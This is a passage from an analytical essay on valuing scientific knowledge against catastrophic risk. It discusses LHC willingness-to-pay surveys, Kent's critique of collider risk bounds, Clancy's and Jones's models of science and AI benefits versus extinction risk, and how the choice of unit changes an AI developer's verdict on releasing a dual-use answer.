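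The Milan figure is also very close to what people say they would pay for other good causes. When they designed the French survey, Florio and Giffoni reviewed 65 studies of environmental, cultural, scientific and technological projects and found a mean of €23.53 per person per year. Individual studies ranged from €1.50 to more than €125, so people distinguish between causes to some extent. But €25 a year may be roughly what a well-disposed student considers a decent contribution to any worthwhile cause.

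### Awareness and approval

About 48% of the students had not heard of the Large Hadron Collider before the interview. Among those willing to pay a yearly tax, students who knew about the collider were about 8 percentage points more likely to choose the top sum, and social science students were 13 points less likely to choose it than science students. Some who refused to pay cited a lack of information. In the French survey, earlier awareness of science was also strongly associated with willingness to pay.

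This need not be a fault, since people who know more about wine will also pay more for a good bottle, and nobody concludes that the wine has no value. But it is awkward for a common scale. If a publicity campaign doubled the number of people who had heard of the Higgs boson, the measured value of the discovery would rise, although physicists would have learned nothing new. An obscure finding in virology would count for almost nothing until someone described it to the public, and its price would then depend largely on the description.

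Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch argued in 1992 that people who answer such questions are often buying moral satisfaction. On this reading, €2 a year measures approval of science. Catalano and colleagues come close to this view when they conclude that their small average points to positive attitudes towards basic science. Approval is a good reason for a government to fund a laboratory, and an elected government might reasonably want to know that 73% of students would accept a small tax. But approval is a poor quantity to subtract from expected deaths, because a person can approve equally strongly of a large discovery and a small one.

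Catalano and colleagues found only five protest answers, fewer than philosophers who think some values have no common measure might have expected. Three students thought governments should pay for such research and two objected to the spending in hard times, so none of the five objected to pricing knowledge. But the students agreed only to share the cost of a machine, which is an ordinary thing to do, and nobody asked them how many lives the Higgs boson was worth. An analyst can get that figure only by combining two separate exchange rates, one between knowledge and money and another between money and risk of death.

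In the Milan pilot, Florio and Giffoni also assume that nobody would pay to avoid a discovery, so the lowest possible value of knowledge is zero. That is reasonable for the Higgs boson, but the assumption matters more in virology, where many people might pay to keep a recipe for a worse virus undiscovered. Most of them would be worried about an outbreak, though, and a withholding rule has already counted that worry as expected harm. Subtracting it from the value of the knowledge would count it twice.

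### From a whole collider to one answer

Suppose, despite all this, that the collider's discoveries are worth €3.2 billion to people who will never use them. The biologist's answer falls 10 life-years short of justifying its release. At $611,000 each, those life-years are worth $6.1 million, or about €5.5 million at the exchange rate in Catalano and colleagues' paper. The answer should therefore be released if what it reveals about immunity is worth at least 1/580 of everything the collider has revealed about matter.

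Some reviewers might be able to judge whether the answer is worth the required fraction of the collider's discoveries, much as funding panels compare projects in different sciences. But the fraction depends heavily on which survey the reviewers trust. If the Milan students' figure of €25 a year applied to every adult in the member states for 30 years, the collider's discoveries would be worth about €360 billion, and the answer would need to be worth only 1/65,000 of that.

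Dividing the total by the number of publications doesn't show what one more answer adds. Spreading €3.2 billion over CERN's 160,000 publications gives an average of €20,000 each, worth about 0.04 life-years. The publications include decades of work from before the collider opened, and most are about matters that the students had never heard of. Their description of the collider mentioned the Higgs boson, dark matter and hidden dimensions. A single paper on magnet cooling may be worth nothing to them by itself, although physicists could not have found the Higgs boson without many such papers.

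Researchers could instead ask the public about the biologist's finding directly. Divided among 481 million adults, €5.5 million is about one cent each. No interviewer can find out whether someone values a fact at one cent, and the smallest positive sum in the student survey was 50 cents a year. If 12 people in every 1,000 said "one euro" to be polite, the total would be €5.8 million and the system would release the answer. Asking about discoveries one at a time would also produce absurd totals. A person who offers 50 cents for each of 10,000 findings has promised €5,000, which she almost certainly doesn't intend to pay.

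Another difficulty is that publishing dangerous knowledge creates its non-use value but also raises the expected harm. Existence value comes from the satisfaction people get from knowing that someone has made a discovery. Others gain that satisfaction only if the biologist publishes her answer, which would also make it available to anyone looking for a more dangerous variant. She could publish the general finding about immunity without the details of the variant, which would preserve most of the satisfaction with less danger.

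### Pricing the end of the world

Particle colliders offer an unusual test of the method because people have put numbers on both the value of the discoveries and the chance of a catastrophe. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people worried that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle of exotic matter that would fuse with ordinary nuclei in a runaway reaction until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this was impossible. They also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays have struck the Moon and the stars for billions of years without destroying them.

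One group used the rate at which stars explode to conclude that the chance of a catastrophe in ten years of operation was below 2 in 100 million. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) examined whether such a bound was small enough. The figure is an upper limit, and the true risk may well be zero.

The value of the Large Hadron Collider's discoveries implies a limit of its own, at a VSL of $14.2 million:

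- The non-use value of €3.2 billion is about $3.5 billion.
- With 8 billion people alive, killing everyone would cost 8 billion × $14.2 million, or about $114 quadrillion.
- The discoveries stop being worth the risk when the probability of catastrophe reaches $3.5 billion ÷ $114 quadrillion, or about 3 in 100 million.

This probability corresponds to about 250 expected deaths. Equivalently, the discoveries are worth 44 cents per person alive, which is what each person would pay to eliminate a 1 in 32 million chance of dying.

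The calculation mixes prices from different years, but correcting for that would change the result by less than a factor of two. Applying an American VSL to the whole world matters more. If the world average were a tenth of the American figure, the acceptable probability would rise to about 3 in 10 million. With the Milan figure in place of the €3.2 billion, the acceptable probability would be about 3.5 in a million. That is slightly more than the limit of three in a million that physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set in the 1940s for the chance that an atomic bomb test would destroy the world.

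Net benefit is the right figure for deciding whether to build the collider. At €2.9 billion, it happens to give nearly the same limit. Once the collider exists, its construction costs can't be recovered, so the decision whether to switch it on should ignore them.

Only some of the people at risk want the discoveries. Florio and colleagues assume that roughly 80 million graduates, mostly in Europe, would pay for the knowledge, whereas a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, most of whom nobody asked. Adding the benefits and harms into one total hides this difference, as it does when an answer protects large companies and exposes small ones.

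### Kent's objection to the physicists

If the physics at Brookhaven was worth as much as the physics at CERN, the bound of 2 in 100 million passes this test. Kent thinks it obviously fails. With 6 billion people alive when he wrote, the bound allowed for 120 expected deaths. He argues that a government would never have authorised the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public. He adds that people usually prefer a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss, and that many deaths together are at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths. A 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone would then be at least as bad as 120 certain deaths, and so also unacceptable.

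Critics told Kent that he had counted the expected harm but left out the benefits of science. He replied that the judgement about 120 certain deaths already takes the benefits into account, since the people refusing would know what the experiment was for. He accepted that the criticism partly applied to his stricter limits, described below. Basic knowledge has some value, he wrote, and a small chance of leading to something that saves many lives, but also a small chance of leading to something terrible. But he pointed out that the physicists had called the risk negligible, and a benefit can justify a risk without making it negligible.

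Kent's reply is good against a defender who has no figure for the benefits, but less decisive against the calculation above. A government that refused to kill 120 people for a collider might still refuse to spend $3.5 billion on a safety programme that would save 250, and officials who use a VSL routinely make the second kind of decision. The two judgements conflict unless certain deaths are worse than the same number of expected deaths spread thinly across many people. Many people think they are, perhaps because 120 certain victims would have a complaint that 8 billion people facing a tiny risk would not. Kent's own principles don't distinguish the two, so he has to reject either the VSL or its use for catastrophes.

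He then considers far stricter limits. He reports that British guidelines for disposing of radioactive waste kept the yearly chance of certain rare accidents, which would typically kill fewer than ten people, below 1 in a million. Killing everyone would be about a billion times worse, so a consistent limit would be about a billion times lower. The table compares the limits over a ten-year experiment.

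| Standard | Largest acceptable chance in ten years | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Non-use value of the Large Hadron Collider, at a VSL of $14.2 million | 3 in 100 million | 250 |
| Equal to the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| Fewer than one expected death | about 1 in 8 billion | 1 |
| Consistency with British limits for radioactive waste | 1 in 100 trillion | 0.00008 |

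Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed the comparison with asteroids. Kent isn't persuaded. He notes that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year would get little sympathy for arguing that natural causes kill far more.

The limit based on radioactive waste also implies a price for knowledge. Ten years at that level of risk would cost about $1,100 in expected deaths, so a laboratory that refused to exceed it would be valuing a decade of physics at no more than $1,100. That seems much too low for anyone who values knowledge at all, including the students who offered €2 a year. The limit makes more sense as a demand to study the danger further when doing so is cheap. Kent believed that more theoretical work, and perhaps careful preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have greatly lowered the bounds on the Brookhaven risk before the full experiment began.

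The figures so far count only people now alive. Kent also supposes that humanity could last as long as the Earth remains habitable, about a billion years, with 10 billion people living for 100 years each. Destroying the Earth would then prevent 10¹⁷ lives, 10 million times as many as are alive now. If each of those counted as much as a present life, the €3.2 billion of discoveries would justify a catastrophe probability of only about 2.5 in a million billion, and the Brookhaven bound would be 8 million times too high. Kent admits that this step is controversial, because it is unclear who bears the loss when future people never exist. Wage and survey data can't settle the question, since they measure only what living people would pay for their own safety.

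Kent wanted governments to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, with advice from experts who have no stake in it. The Brookhaven experiment illustrates the need for this. In the first version of their report, one group of physicists said that bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the phrase after Kent objected, but by then, as he understood it, the government had relied partly on the original report in allowing the experiment to go ahead.

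## What happens when all of science is weighed against biological catastrophe

Kent asked whether one collider was worth a tiny chance of destroying the world. Matt Clancy, a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, asked a similar question about all of science in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024). If a donor makes research more productive, people become richer and healthier, but terrorists may also sooner be able to design viruses deadlier than any in nature. Clancy measures income, health and pandemic deaths in one unit and calculates how dangerous science would have to be for the donor to do more harm than good.

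### One unit for income and life

Clancy gives each person who is alive in a given year a wellbeing score of

u = 2 + ln(income that year ÷ income today),

and gives the dead zero. Someone on today's income scores 2. Because the formula uses a logarithm, each doubling of income adds the same amount, about 0.69, and a person ten times as rich scores about 4.3. A 1% raise adds about 0.01, so one healthy year of life counts as much as a 1% raise for 200 people for a year. The 2 is therefore an exchange rate between life and money. Clancy took it from the framework that Open Philanthropy uses to compare causes.

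The formula counts a rich person's death as worse than a poor person's, a problem that also arises when the VSL is applied across borders. Clancy avoids the problem within a generation by assuming that everyone alive in the same year has the same income.

### A parent's choice

Clancy introduces his model with a parent who expects a child to be born just as a "time of perils" begins, when small groups become able to engineer pandemics. From then on, each year everyone has an extra chance d of dying from one. The parent can't stop science for good but could pause it for a year, which would delay the danger by a year.

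- Without the pause, the child spends one more year exposed to the risk d. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2 × d × U, where U is the wellbeing of one lifetime.
- The benefits of that year of science reach only the grandchild, because new technology takes decades to spread. The grandchild's lifetime wellbeing rises by a fraction x through higher income and a fraction y through longer life, a gain of (x + y) × U.

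Science is worth continuing if 2d is less than x + y, or d < (x + y) ÷ 2.

Clancy estimates that a year of science raises incomes by 0.25% in every later year. That adds 0.0025 to a yearly score of 2, so x is 0.125%. Global life expectancy had been rising by 0.338 years per year, and he credits science with 56% of that rise, or 0.19 years. Dividing this by a lifespan of about 73 years gives a y of 0.261%. The break-even value of d is (0.125% + 0.261%) ÷ 2, or about 0.2% a year.

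If the parent also cares about a great-grandchild, three lives are at risk and two receive the benefits, so the break-even rises to 2(x + y) ÷ 3, or about 0.26%. A longer view favours science in this model as long as the benefits last.

### The full model

The full model compares the total wellbeing of everyone on Earth if science continues with the total if it stops for a year. The danger begins in 15 years, and a pandemic started anywhere would reach the rest of the world within months. The benefits take 74 years to reach the average person, because Clancy allows 20 years for a discovery to become a technology and 54 for the technology to spread beyond the richest countries. He also assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much, most likely through AI, that past trends are no longer a guide. At first, he assumes that wellbeing after such a change would be the same with or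 without the pause, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

Clancy reports the results as a return per dollar spent on science, where a return of 1 equals the good done by giving the dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

| Added yearly risk of death | Where the figure comes from | Return, simple health model | Return, realistic health model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No time of perils | 331 | 69 |
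| 0.0021% | Superforecasters | 326 | 68 |
| 0.0385% | Biosecurity experts | 239 | 48 |
| 0.13% | Break-even, realistic health model | 43 | 0 |
| 0.1545% | Break-even, simple health model | 0 | below 0 |

The simple model has a closed formula, but in it a small fall in mortality makes the population grow faster for ever, and much of the return comes from people who would otherwise never be born. The realistic model lets medical progress slow down and holds the number of births fixed, so it counts only deaths among people who are born anyway. These changes cut the return by about four-fifths, but the break-even risk hardly changes, because the harm from the perils shrinks along with the benefits. Whether to count people who would otherwise never be born therefore matters a lot to a donor comparing science with cash transfers, but not much to one who only wants to know whether science does net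 harm.

Clancy's text gives the higher break-even as 0.16%. To reach it, pandemics would have to kill half of humanity every 320 years, or 1% every six or seven years.

### Where the risk figures come from

The two forecasts come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts debated long-run dangers and then revised their estimates. Clancy used answers from up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100, and the median expert gave about 10%.

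To turn these answers into d, Clancy first converted them to yearly probabilities. He raised them slightly, because some forecasters expected AI to transform the world before a pandemic could happen. He then assumed that pandemics killing between 1% and 10% of people kill 2% on average, and that larger ones short of extinction kill 20%. Finally, he counted only the increase over today's risk.

The superforecasters' d is equivalent to one extra COVID-19 every 48 years, and the experts' d to one about every two and a half years. The break-even d in the simple model is about 4 times the experts' d and more than 70 times the superforecasters'. Clancy calls the evidence for any rise in risk weak because the forecasters disagreed with each other by more than the size of the rise.

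### What newer forecasts would change

The tournament ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its forecasters could hardly have allowed for what AI has since made possible. A forecast made in 2025 or 2026 would reverse the verdict on deaths alone only if it put d at about four times the experts' old figure. Many alarming forecasts would fall far short of that. If a new survey found that AI had raised the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic killing 100,000 people from 0.3% to 1.5%, that would add about 0.000015% to each person's yearly risk in a population of 8 billion, a ten-thousandth of the break-even. If the same epidemics killed 100 million people on average, d would rise by about 0.015%, still only a tenth of the break-even. The model therefore needs a forecast of how many people would die, which can't be derived from the frequency of outbreaks alone.

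*Global health 2050* cites an estimate of 2.5 million deaths a year from natural respiratory pandemics, about 0.03% of the world's population. Engineered pandemics would have to kill five times as many people every year before the harms of ordinary scientific progress outweighed its benefits.

Newer forecasts of AI progress could matter more than newer forecasts of pandemics. With a 2% yearly chance of a transformed world, the present era has a 22% chance of lasting the 74 years until the benefits arrive. At 5% a year, that chance falls to about 2%, while the perils still begin in 15 years. In Clancy's simple formula, a 5% yearly chance lowers the break-even from 0.1545% to about 0.014%, which is below the experts' d but still above the superforecasters'. Using the experts' d, the expected harms of science outweigh its benefits once the yearly chance passes about 3.7%, which implies roughly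 even odds of a transformed world within 18 years. Clancy doesn't report this calculation, and it may understate the benefits of science, because AI that transformed the economy could also shorten the 74 years.

AI could also weaken the case for a pause. If biologists have already published what a terrorist needs, and only better AI is needed to use it, then pausing science delays the benefits but not the danger. Clancy finds a return of 305 in that case at the experts' level of risk, and the return stays positive at any level of risk short of certain death. A forecaster who raises d because of AI should also say whether new discoveries in biology still affect when the danger arrives.

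### Changing the weight of a life-year

The number 2 looks like the weakest part of the model, since a different foundation might easily have chosen another. If w is the score for a healthy year at today's income, the income gain x becomes 0.25% ÷ w, while the health gain y stays at 0.261%. The family version then gives these break-evens:

| Weight of a healthy year | Income gain x | Break-even d |
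|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | about 0.26% |
| 2 | 0.125% | about 0.19% |
| 4 | 0.0625% | about 0.16% |
| Unlimited | 0 | about 0.13% |

Even if income had no weight relative to life, the benefits of science would still exceed its expected harm at more than three times the experts' estimate of d. The weight on income matters little because most of the benefit is extra life and the harm is lost life, which can be compared directly.

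The weight would determine the conclusion if science made people richer but no healthier. The break-even would then be half of x, which is 0.0625% at a weight of 2 and about 0.03% at a weight of 4. Since the experts' d is 0.0385%, any weight above about 3.2 would reverse the conclusion. This case applies when an AI developer is deciding about a question with purely commercial benefits. A decision about a vaccine mostly falls under the first case, where science also improves health.

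### When the whole future is at stake

The calculation so far counts only the lives a pandemic takes. But some pandemics might end civilisation, and then everything that would have come later would be lost too. Clancy infers from the tournament that superforecasters put the yearly risk of extinction in the time of perils at 0.00016%, while experts put it at 0.02286%, more than 140 times higher. Extinction accounts for more than half of the experts' d.

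To include this, Clancy needs a value, F, for the future after the present era ends. F is measured in years of the world's current wellbeing, where one year is 8 billion people at a score of 2 each. The expected loss from bringing the danger forward by a year is roughly the yearly extinction risk multiplied by F. A pause is better once this loss exceeds the net benefit of a year of science.

Clancy's results imply that this net benefit is worth between about 8 and 53 days of the world's current wellbeing, depending on the health model and the forecast. With the simple health model and the experts' forecast, it is worth about 39 days, or 0.107 years, so the break-even F is 0.107 ÷ 0.0002286, or about 470 years. Clancy's exact figure is 472 years, which falls to 95 with the realistic health model. With the superforecasters' risk estimate, these figures are 90,964 and 18,967 years, respectively.

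Nobody can observe F, but a discount rate implies a value for it. Clancy assumes that the population stays constant, incomes grow by 1% a year, and each later year counts slightly less than the one before. The table applies his formula to several rates. US regulators often use 3%, as in the earlier prices of a life-year. The longest-run rate in 2023 US government guidance is 1.1%, and a 2022 Open Philanthropy report on the benefits of research used 0.2%.

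| Yearly discount rate | Value of the future, in years of current world wellbeing | Verdict on the superforecasters' risk | Verdict on the experts' risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 39 | continue | continue |
| 1.1% | 132 | continue | continue with simple health, pause with realistic health |
| 0.2% | about 1,750 | continue | pause |
| 0.05% | about 22,000 | continue with simple health, pause with realistic health | pause |
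| 0.01% | about 510,000 | pause | pause |

If we accept the experts' forecast, the verdict depends on a choice between 0.2% and 3%, which economists and philosophers have long disputed. Surveys can't settle this as they might settle the weight of a life-year, because the people whose lives are being valued do not exist yet. F also has no natural upper limit. Clancy notes that a one in a trillion chance of settling the galaxy, with a population billions of times larger for billions of years, would outweigh everything else in the calculation. Anyone who takes that seriously would favor pausing science for almost any extinction risk.

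### Which forecasters to believe

Clancy thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. Participants in the tournament also predicted each other's answers, and those who did this best gave lower risks of extinction. The most accurate fifth of superforecasters put the risk by 2100 at 0.4% and the least accurate fifth at 7%. People who worried most about AI also gave natural disasters such as asteroids a 0.14% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, against 0.01% among those who worried least. Since AI has no bearing on asteroids, the most worried people seem to be more pessimistic in general.

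These are reasonable grounds for leaning one way, though they are weaker than a track record. Someone who predicts other people's opinions well may just hold the ordinary opinion. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and no one has ever had feedback on a forecast of human extinction. Clancy gives a 1 in 4 chance that the experts are right, even odds that new biology is still needed to create the danger, and even odds that faster science would not also produce a cure for it. Multiplying these gives about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk.

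Clancy stops there, partly because he distrusts models that reach so far beyond experience, but the calculation can be continued. A 6% chance that the experts' extinction risk is correct averages out to a yearly risk of about 1.4 in 100,000. At that risk, science breaks even if the future is worth roughly 2,000 years of current wellbeing with realistic health, or 9,000 with simple health. At a discount rate of 0.2% the future is worth about 1,750 years, so science passes comfortably with simple health and only just with realistic health. A policy can be more than 90% likely to be good and still be barely good on average, and Clancy acknowledges that large enough losses in the bad 6% could dominate the decision.

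His case for faster science also relies on researchers responding to danger. US health research funding roughly follows the number of deaths from each disease, and the infectious disease institute received large increases after AIDS appeared and again when officials feared bioterrorism. During COVID-19, the number of clinical trials grew by more than expected deaths would have predicted. If new threats draw in researchers this quickly, faster science could shorten the time of perils as well as start it earlier. But a pandemic that ends civilisation would leave nobody to respond, so this argument works only if a smaller disaster comes first. The forecasters think a survivable disaster is much more likely than one that ends civilisation.

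### How quickly extra consumption loses its value

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, examined the same trade-off for AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He supposes that AI could raise economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone, and asks how much of that risk people should accept. His answer depends mostly on the shape of the formula relating income to wellbeing, which Clancy fixed from the start.

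Jones writes wellbeing in a year as

u = ū + c^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ),

where c is consumption relative to today and ū is a constant that makes life better than death. The number γ measures *curvature*, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1 the formula becomes ū + ln c, the same form as Clancy's, and wellbeing rises without limit. Above 1 it has a ceiling. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times their yearly consumption ($250,000 against $40,000), where Clancy's 2 implies twice. With γ = 2 and a value of 6 today, the formula is u = 7 − 1/c. Doubling consumption raises the score from 6 to 6.5, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7.

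In his first model, society chooses how many years to run the AI, and each year brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 times yearly consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. As people get richer, they value life more relative to further consumption, so at some point they should stop running the AI.

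- At γ = 1, the value of life reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. Society runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a 33% chance of extinction.
- At γ = 2, it reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57%. Society stops after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4% chance.
- If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the limit is 5, which is already below today's value of 6, and society should not start at any γ of 1 or more.

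Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures. His second model avoids them by calculating the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking.

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and halved mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

The third column shows how much the ceiling matters. At γ = 2, infinite consumption adds one point to a score of 6, which would justify a risk of 1 in 7. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver part of that point anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%. At γ of 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values of γ above 1.

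Choosing a γ of 2 rather than 3 makes little difference once AI also halves mortality, which in his model lengthens the average life from 100 years to 200. Lost lives and longer lives are measured in the same unit, so the curvature of consumption barely affects the comparison. The weight of a life-year had little effect on Clancy's verdict for the same reason, and nor does curvature. In the family version, with incomes growing by 1% a year for 74 years, raising γ from 1 to 2 lowers the break-even only from about 0.18% to 0.15%.

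### When caring about the future favours the gamble

In Clancy's model, valuing the future more strengthens the case for a pause. Jones finds the same when AI brings only wealth. In the infinite-consumption case at γ = 2, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

Jones explains this surprising result with an example. If the same number of people are born each year forever and AI doubles how long they live, the population doubles permanently. Someone who adds up wellbeing without discounting would then accept up to a 50% chance of extinction. Giving future generations more weight also raises the value of their longer lives.

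In the realistic version of Clancy's model, a pause delays the benefits of science by a year, whereas people who refuse the gamble in Jones's model lose the longer lives for good. A society that can wait until the technology is safer and then use it faces the choice in Clancy's model, even if it holds Jones's values. Jones acknowledges that he left out investment in safety and that waiting for the risk to fall might be best. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, though he points out that many people would find extinction worse.

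His later work allows for such investment. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from a VSL of $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than the yearly output of about $85,000 per American. Whether to spend that much depends on how far the spending reduces the risk. His baseline has a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and he assumes that a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of national output every year for the ten years. If the risk is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%. Neither figure places any value on future generations, so a reader who rejects every entry in the long-run table above could still accept both. In some of his scenarios the best amount is zero, mainly where the risk is low and spending does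 little to reduce it.

At the same VSL, removing the added pandemic risk of 0.0385% a year that the experts estimated would be worth $3,850 a year to the average American. With the superforecasters' estimate of 0.0021%, it would be worth $210. Both are high prices for a danger that is too small, in Clancy's model, to justify slowing science, so a risk can be worth paying to reduce even when the activity that causes it is clearly worth continuing.

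Another extension, the Effective Altruism Forum post *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, uses Jones's model to work out how long a pause in AI should last. Its author added a correction in August 2025, after finding that the code had returned answers that were only locally best. With the corrected code, some pause is optimal in cases where the original code had found none to be.

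### From all of science to one answer

A verdict on science as a whole is an average over all its findings. In the family version, with the experts' d, a year of science does harm equal to 0.077% of a lifetime's wellbeing and brings a benefit of 0.386%, so the harm is a fifth of the benefit. Suppose the benefit is spread evenly over all findings but the whole danger comes from one finding in 1,000. Each dangerous finding then does about 200 times as much harm as good, and leaving those findings out would remove all of the danger and lose a thousandth of the benefit. Science as a whole can therefore pass Clancy's test easily even if the biologist's answer fails it, and we can't tell from his model which kind of finding her answer is. Clancy makes the same point about gain-of-function research, which he treats as an exception to his advice.

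In a 1955 article that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate and that secrecy in science lasts perhaps half a decade. If he was right, a developer that withholds the biologist's answer gains a few years at best. Clancy replies that a few years may be valuable if AI is about to bring better defences.

The idea of a delay applies to a single answer better than the totals do. Suppose the biologist's answer adds its 50 life-years of expected harm evenly over ten years, and another laboratory would publish the same finding in two years. Withholding the answer then prevents only 10 life-years of harm. It also gives up only two years of the benefits, which is 8 life-years if the 40 are spread evenly over a decade too. The harm still exceeds the benefit, but refusing now saves a net 2 life-years instead of 10,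 and a small error in either estimate would reverse the verdict.

Clancy's benefits are no easier to divide among individual discoveries than the collider's were, because he uses trends in income and life expectancy to estimate what a year of research does for the average person three generations later. He also gives no separate credit for non-use value, so a finding that only explained something about immunity would score zero until it led to a treatment or a product.

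He recommends treating faster science and safer science as separate goals and funding each with its own programmes, just as a government might cut taxes to encourage growth while subsidising clean energy. A foundation with a budget can do this, but a developer with a withholding rule makes only one decision about each question, and that decision affects both goals.

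## Whether the choice of scale decides the verdict

Changing the weight of a life-year hardly affected Clancy's verdict on science as a whole, because lives made up most of both the benefit and the harm. The verdict on a single answer is more sensitive to such changes, because an answer often helps one group of people and endangers another.

A doctor asks an AI system why a drug fails against some strains of a virus. The answer would help hospitals treat elderly patients, preventing 0.05 expected deaths among people who each have 10 QALYs left. It would also help anyone trying to create a resistant strain, raising the chance of an outbreak that kills 10,000 people by 2 in a million. That adds 0.02 expected deaths, with each victim losing 30 QALYs.

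### The same answer on six scales

The table uses the American VSL of $14.2 million, the top of NICE's range (£35,000 per QALY) and an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound.

| Scale | Benefit | Harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.05 | 0.02 | release |
| Dollars, both sides at the VSL | $710,000 | $284,000 | release |
| QALYs | 0.5 | 0.6 | withhold |
| QALYs, discounted at 3% a year | 0.43 | 0.39 | release |
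| Benefit at £35,000 per QALY, harm at the VSL | $22,750 | $284,000 | withhold |
| Benefit at the VSL, harm at £35,000 per QALY | $710,000 | $27,300 | release |

The first two rows always give the same verdict, because multiplying both sides by $14.2 million can't change which is larger. For the same reason, a developer that counts everything in QALYs will withhold the answer whatever dollar value it gives a QALY, unless the sum also includes something other than health, such as a hospital's savings.

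Counting deaths and counting QALYs give different verdicts because release prevents 2.5 hospital deaths for each outbreak death it causes, but an outbreak death loses three times as many QALYs as a hospital death. A system that counts deaths releases an answer if it prevents more than one death for each one it causes, while a system that counts QALYs requires more than three. The choice of unit therefore decides the verdict for every answer whose ratio of deaths prevented to deaths caused is between 1 and 3. If a death in either group lost the same number of QALYs, the two units would always give the same verdict.

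A developer that chooses between deaths and lost years of life as its unit is also choosing which to prioritize preventing, even if it picks the unit for convenience.

The verdict also depends on the discount rate, which economists dispute. If each QALY is a year in full health and the treatment and the outbreak both happen now, a 3% rate shrinks the patients' 10 QALYs to 8.5 and the outbreak victims' 30 to 19.6, which changes the verdict from withhold to release. The break-even rate is about 2%, so the verdict changes back to withhold at 1.1%, the longest-run rate in the 2023 US guidance.

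The last two rows repeat the mistake of using the British price on one side and the American price on the other. The first of these favours withholding by more than 12 to 1, and the second favours release by 26 to 1.

### What would reverse each verdict

Counted in QALYs, the answer falls short by only 0.1, or about five weeks of healthy life for one person, so any knowledge worth that much would reverse the verdict. A reviewer who thinks that understanding drug resistance has any scientific value beyond these patients would probably value it at more than that. Smaller changes to the health estimates would also reverse the verdict, for instance if the patients had just over 12 QALYs left instead of 10.

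The verdict at the VSL is harder to reverse. If only the weight on deaths changed, a death in a mass outbreak would have to count at least 2.5 times as much as a death in a hospital ward. Some people would accept that weight. Kent thinks many deaths together are at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths, and an outbreak also closes schools and frightens people who never fall ill. Counting survivors might be enough without any special weight on deaths. The US transport department counts a serious injury as 0.105 of a death, so about 14 serious injuries for each death would make the harm equal to the benefit.

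Reviewers can test how the verdict on the same answer changes with the rise in the probability of an outbreak, the number they know least about. If that rise is below about 1.7 in a million, the system releases the answer whether it counts QALYs or deaths. Above 5 in a million, it withholds the answer on either scale. The choice between the two changes the verdict only between those values. If the mistaken scales are also allowed, the choice of scale matters from 0.16 to 52 in a million, a 325-fold range.

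The share of verdicts that depend on the scale is determined by how the ratio of benefit to harm varies among the answers a developer reviews. Suppose that, counted in deaths, the ratio runs from a thousandth to a thousand and each tenfold step is equally common. If each outbreak victim loses three times as many quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) as each patient gains, the choice between deaths and QALYs decides about 8% of verdicts. Letting people mix the value of a statistical life with NICE's price per QALY would put about 42% in dispute. Both shares would be higher if real answers cluster near a ratio of one, which they may, since developers don't send obvious cases to review.

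### How the EPA took health benefits out of dollars

Official values change more often than you might expect from their precise figures. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. It made the change in the preamble to a routine rule on new gas turbines, published on 15 January, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026).

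In the economic analysis for the rule, EPA (2026) argued that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". Analysts had often multiplied tons of pollution by an average benefit per ton, which treats a ton released near a city the same as one released in a desert. The agency also considered the effects of pollution less certain where the air already meets national standards. It will keep estimating emissions in tons until it is confident enough in its models to put a dollar value on the effects, and it plans to seek peer review of any new methods.

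The agency kept the costs in dollars. At a 3% discount rate, the analysis estimates that the rule will save companies between $33.8 million and $87.0 million, mainly because some large, efficient turbines will face looser limits and burn less fuel. Adding up the agency's yearly figures to 2032, nitrogen oxide emissions would fall by about 765 tons at the lower saving and rise by about 220 tons at the higher one. Whether the second outcome is better depends on how a ton of pollution affects people's health, and the agency declined to put a dollar value on that. The savings also include 30 years of fuel for each turbine, while the emissions figures stop at 2032.

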